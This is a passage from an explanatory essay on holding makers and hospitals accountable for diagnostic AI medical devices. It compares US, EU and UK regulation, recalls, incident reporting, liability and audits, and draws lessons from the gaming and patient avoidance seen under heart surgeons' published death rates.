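American rules don't require most makers of diagnostic AI to show that patients benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues say the vast majority of AI devices have used the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may have reached the market in the same way. A company whose device has no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo pathway, which requires it to show safety and effectiveness independently.

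A new drug needs "substantial evidence" that it works, typically from large randomised trials whose main outcome the company fixed in advance. The FDA approves many drugs on surrogate outcomes such as tumour shrinkage, but a drug company still has to test its own product on patients, and the maker of a 510(k) device often doesn't have to.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, covering risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) explains that the paper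 would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports that approach in principle but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Neither document is binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in the year starting October 2026, the FDA wants to finalize its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetimes and to draft guidance on generative AI.

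The most concrete step is an FDA contract with ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, which announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans to analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results are some way off. The project's value for patients will depend on whether hospitals contribute data on patient outcomes as well as error rates.

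### What European and British rules ask for

European law comes closer to requiring evidence about patients. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers must show a clinical benefit, defined as a positive effect on a person's health, expressed through a meaningful, measurable outcome that matters to patients. But the definition accepts outcomes "related to diagnosis" and positive effects on how doctors manage patients, so a company can argue that an accurate answer is itself the benefit. The preamble to the companion regulation on laboratory tests takes this view, which is very close to that of people who judge AI by its accuracy. It places the benefit of such tests in accurate information and notes that the patient's final outcome depends on what treatment is available.

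The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that these include most AI medical devices, because most need an outside body to check them before sale. Their makers will have to arrange for automatic logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale, among other things. Logs could supply several entries in the woman's record, but the Act only requires them to be kept for at least six months. Her cancer was found after seven months, so the logs could already have been deleted.

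These duties don't apply yet. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. They were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

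Medical devices may escape most of these duties before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the device regulations the main rules for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The proposal isn't law yet, but the European Parliament's health committee has backed revisions that largely keep it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The industry body MedTech Europe wanted a single set of rules and was disappointed that the July amendment didn't provide one (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies that are paid for independent checks, warns that reducing these checks and exempting devices from the AI Act could put patients at risk.

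In Great Britain, makers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices and reporting serious incidents since June 2025. British and American regulators also discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The health service's decisions about which tools to use may matter more. NICE has allowed AI in colonoscopy only temporarily while companies collect evidence, and Yesil reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period. A company that has to produce results by a fixed date or lose its customers is accountable in a way that the maker of a cleared American device usually isn't.

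### Comparing the ways to hold someone to account

| Method | Who answers, and for what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated benefit claim | The maker, for an average effect it promised | A maker can promise only accuracy |
| Outcome registry | Makers and hospitals, for results in many patients | Some hospitals have sicker patients |
| Incident reports | The people involved, for one event | Staff often don't know that the AI missed something |
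| Recall | The maker, for a faulty product | A product can work as designed and help nobody |
| Payment tied to results | The maker or hospital, for meeting a target | Chance can decide who gets paid |
| Liability | Whoever a court finds at fault, for harm to one patient | Causation is hard to prove |
| Independent audit | Makers and hospitals, for how they test and use a system | Good procedures may not improve health |

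A claim that an AI tool benefits patients is useful only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Supports earlier detection" is too vague. A maker could instead claim that deaths among emergency patients with suspected sepsis fall by at least one percentage point when a nurse answers at least 80% of alerts within 15 minutes. If deaths don't fall even though nurses answered 85% of alerts on time, the maker has to explain why. The hospital has to explain if its nurses answered only 30% on time.

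Incident reports can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. ECRI (2026) opened its reporting network to AI errors in August, and its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that reports had begun to arrive. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A hospital with 12 reports may be more dangerous than one with three, or it may use the software four times as often, or its staff may be more willing to report. Missed diagnoses are especially easy to overlook because nothing seems wrong when the patient goes home.

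Recalls give firmer evidence of product faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before sale might have caught some of the faults.

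Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said that the vast majority of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That alone doesn't show that untested devices are more likely to fail, because most AI devices have had no trial. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company could fix a fault without appearing in the figures. The ultrasound machines that found South Korea's harmless thyroid tumours were working properly, so there was no reason to recall them.

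Paying makers for results gives them a reason to care about patients, but it is unfair when the number of cases is small. Suppose a screening service examines 20,000 women and expects 35 interval cancers without AI. A company promises to reduce that by 12%, to 31, and gets a bonus if it succeeds. Even if the software works as promised, there is about a one in four chance that the service will record 35 or more. If the software is useless, the company still has about the same chance of earning the bonus, because the service may record 31 or fewer by luck. Pooling data from several million women would mostly solve this, but it would delay payment by years.

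Liability can compensate an injured patient, which none of the other methods is designed to do. A 2024 EU directive is meant to make claims easier for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technically complex for the injured person to prove. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which would help most where somebody has kept a decision record.

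An auditor can check a system before anyone is hurt. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) gives Schabacker's example of a hospital that requires a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has read. A brief glance may satisfy the rule, but the hospital won't know how often its reviewers catch serious errors unless it tests them. An auditor could add X-rays with known cancers that the AI missed to the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use.

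### What surgeons' report cards did

Heart surgery is a long-running test of accountability for outcomes. In the early 1990s, New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations, first by hospital and then by surgeon. Pennsylvania soon did the same. Patients could avoid surgeons with poor results, and surgeons had a strong reason to improve.

Publishing raw death rates would punish surgeons who take the sickest patients, so the states used risk adjustment. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from age, heart function, other diseases and so on. Adding up these risks gives the number of deaths one would expect if an average surgeon had operated on the same patients. Then

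adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × state average.

Suppose the state's average death rate is 2.5% and two surgeons each do 200 operations. The first has eight deaths when the model predicted ten, and the second has four when it predicted three. The first surgeon's raw death rate is higher (4% versus 2%), but that surgeon's adjusted rate is lower (2.0% versus 3.3%).

New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, which supporters counted as a success. Part of the fall came from surgical departments recording more risk factors, which raised the number of expected deaths and so lowered the adjusted rate. The share of patients listed as having chronic lung disease, for instance, rose from about 7% to about 17% in two years, too fast to reflect a real change in the population.

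Some surgeons may also have avoided sicker patients. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. In 2003 the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the report cards appeared, surgeons did more bypass operations on healthier patients, and severely ill patients had worse outcomes.

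Other researchers disagree. A 1998 study of older patients found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole (33% against 19%), and that New Yorkers became slightly less likely to go to another state for the operation. So surgeons probably weren't turning away many patients who then had surgery elsewhere. But the study included only people who had the operation, so it missed those who never got one. Dranove and colleagues also followed heart attack patients who might have needed surgery. The evidence that surgeons avoided some patients seems fairly good, although nobody knows how many people this harmed.

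Perfect risk adjustment would remove the reason to avoid sick patients, but no model includes everything a surgeon can see. Suppose ten frail patients each have a 20% risk of dying in surgery and a 40% risk of dying without it. The model, which has no measure of frailty, puts their surgical risk at 10%. Operating on all ten saves two lives on average, but it also adds two deaths to the surgeon's record when the model predicts one. A surgeon who refuses to operate on them avoids a worse rating, but on average two more of the patients die.

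Chance also affects outcomes. A surgeon of average skill who does 200 operations a year, each with a 2.5% risk of death, would have five deaths on average, but has a 13% chance of eight or more. In a state with 100 such surgeons, about 13 would have death rates at least 60% above average in any one year by chance alone.

Developers and hospitals could respond to outcome targets for AI in similar ways. A company could refuse to sell to a hospital with long waits for CT, because late treatment would worsen its results. It could also design its software to reject blurred or unusual images, which often come from patients too ill to keep still, and report results only for the images the software read. Unlike surgeons, developers could also make cancer look more survivable by having their software diagnose more harmless tumours. Thyroid scans had this effect in South Korea, and adjusting for tumour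 size wouldn't fully correct for it. Counting outcomes among everyone eligible for the test, including people whose images the software rejected, would stop developers from improving their results by rejecting images or diagnosing harmless tumours.

### The case for judging conduct

Some people would rather judge developers, hospitals and clinicians by what they do than by how their patients fare, because clinicians can control how carefully they read an alert but not whether a tumour responds to treatment. Negligence law mostly works this way already, since a doctor who acted reasonably isn't liable just because the patient died. Judging conduct also gives surgeons less reason to refuse the frail patients in the example above, because a surgeon can show that operating was the right decision even if the patient dies.

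Conduct is also quicker to check than outcomes. A developer should be able to show how it tested each version and what limits it told buyers about. A hospital should know who can change a setting and who reviews the effects. A clinician who overrides a serious warning should record a reason, although staff who have to type one 40 times a day may start entering a standard phrase instead of an honest reason.

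The weakness of this approach is that careful people can follow bad standards. American radiologists who used computer-aided mammography were using a technology that the FDA had approved and Medicare paid for, and the doctors who operated on small thyroid tumours in South Korea were treating real cancers. An auditor who compared their conduct with the usual practice of the time would have found little wrong. Only comparisons of outcomes across large numbers of patients showed that the practice itself was the problem. Results from a single surgeon or hospital couldn't have shown this.

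So a regulator that judges conduct still needs outcome data to decide which conduct to require, but it can act on a hospital without waiting for a death there. In the case of the woman with lung cancer, the hospital could have checked the stored scores of its past cancer patients before raising the threshold and counted how many would no longer trigger an alert. If it didn't, it was careless, whether or not an alert would have saved her.
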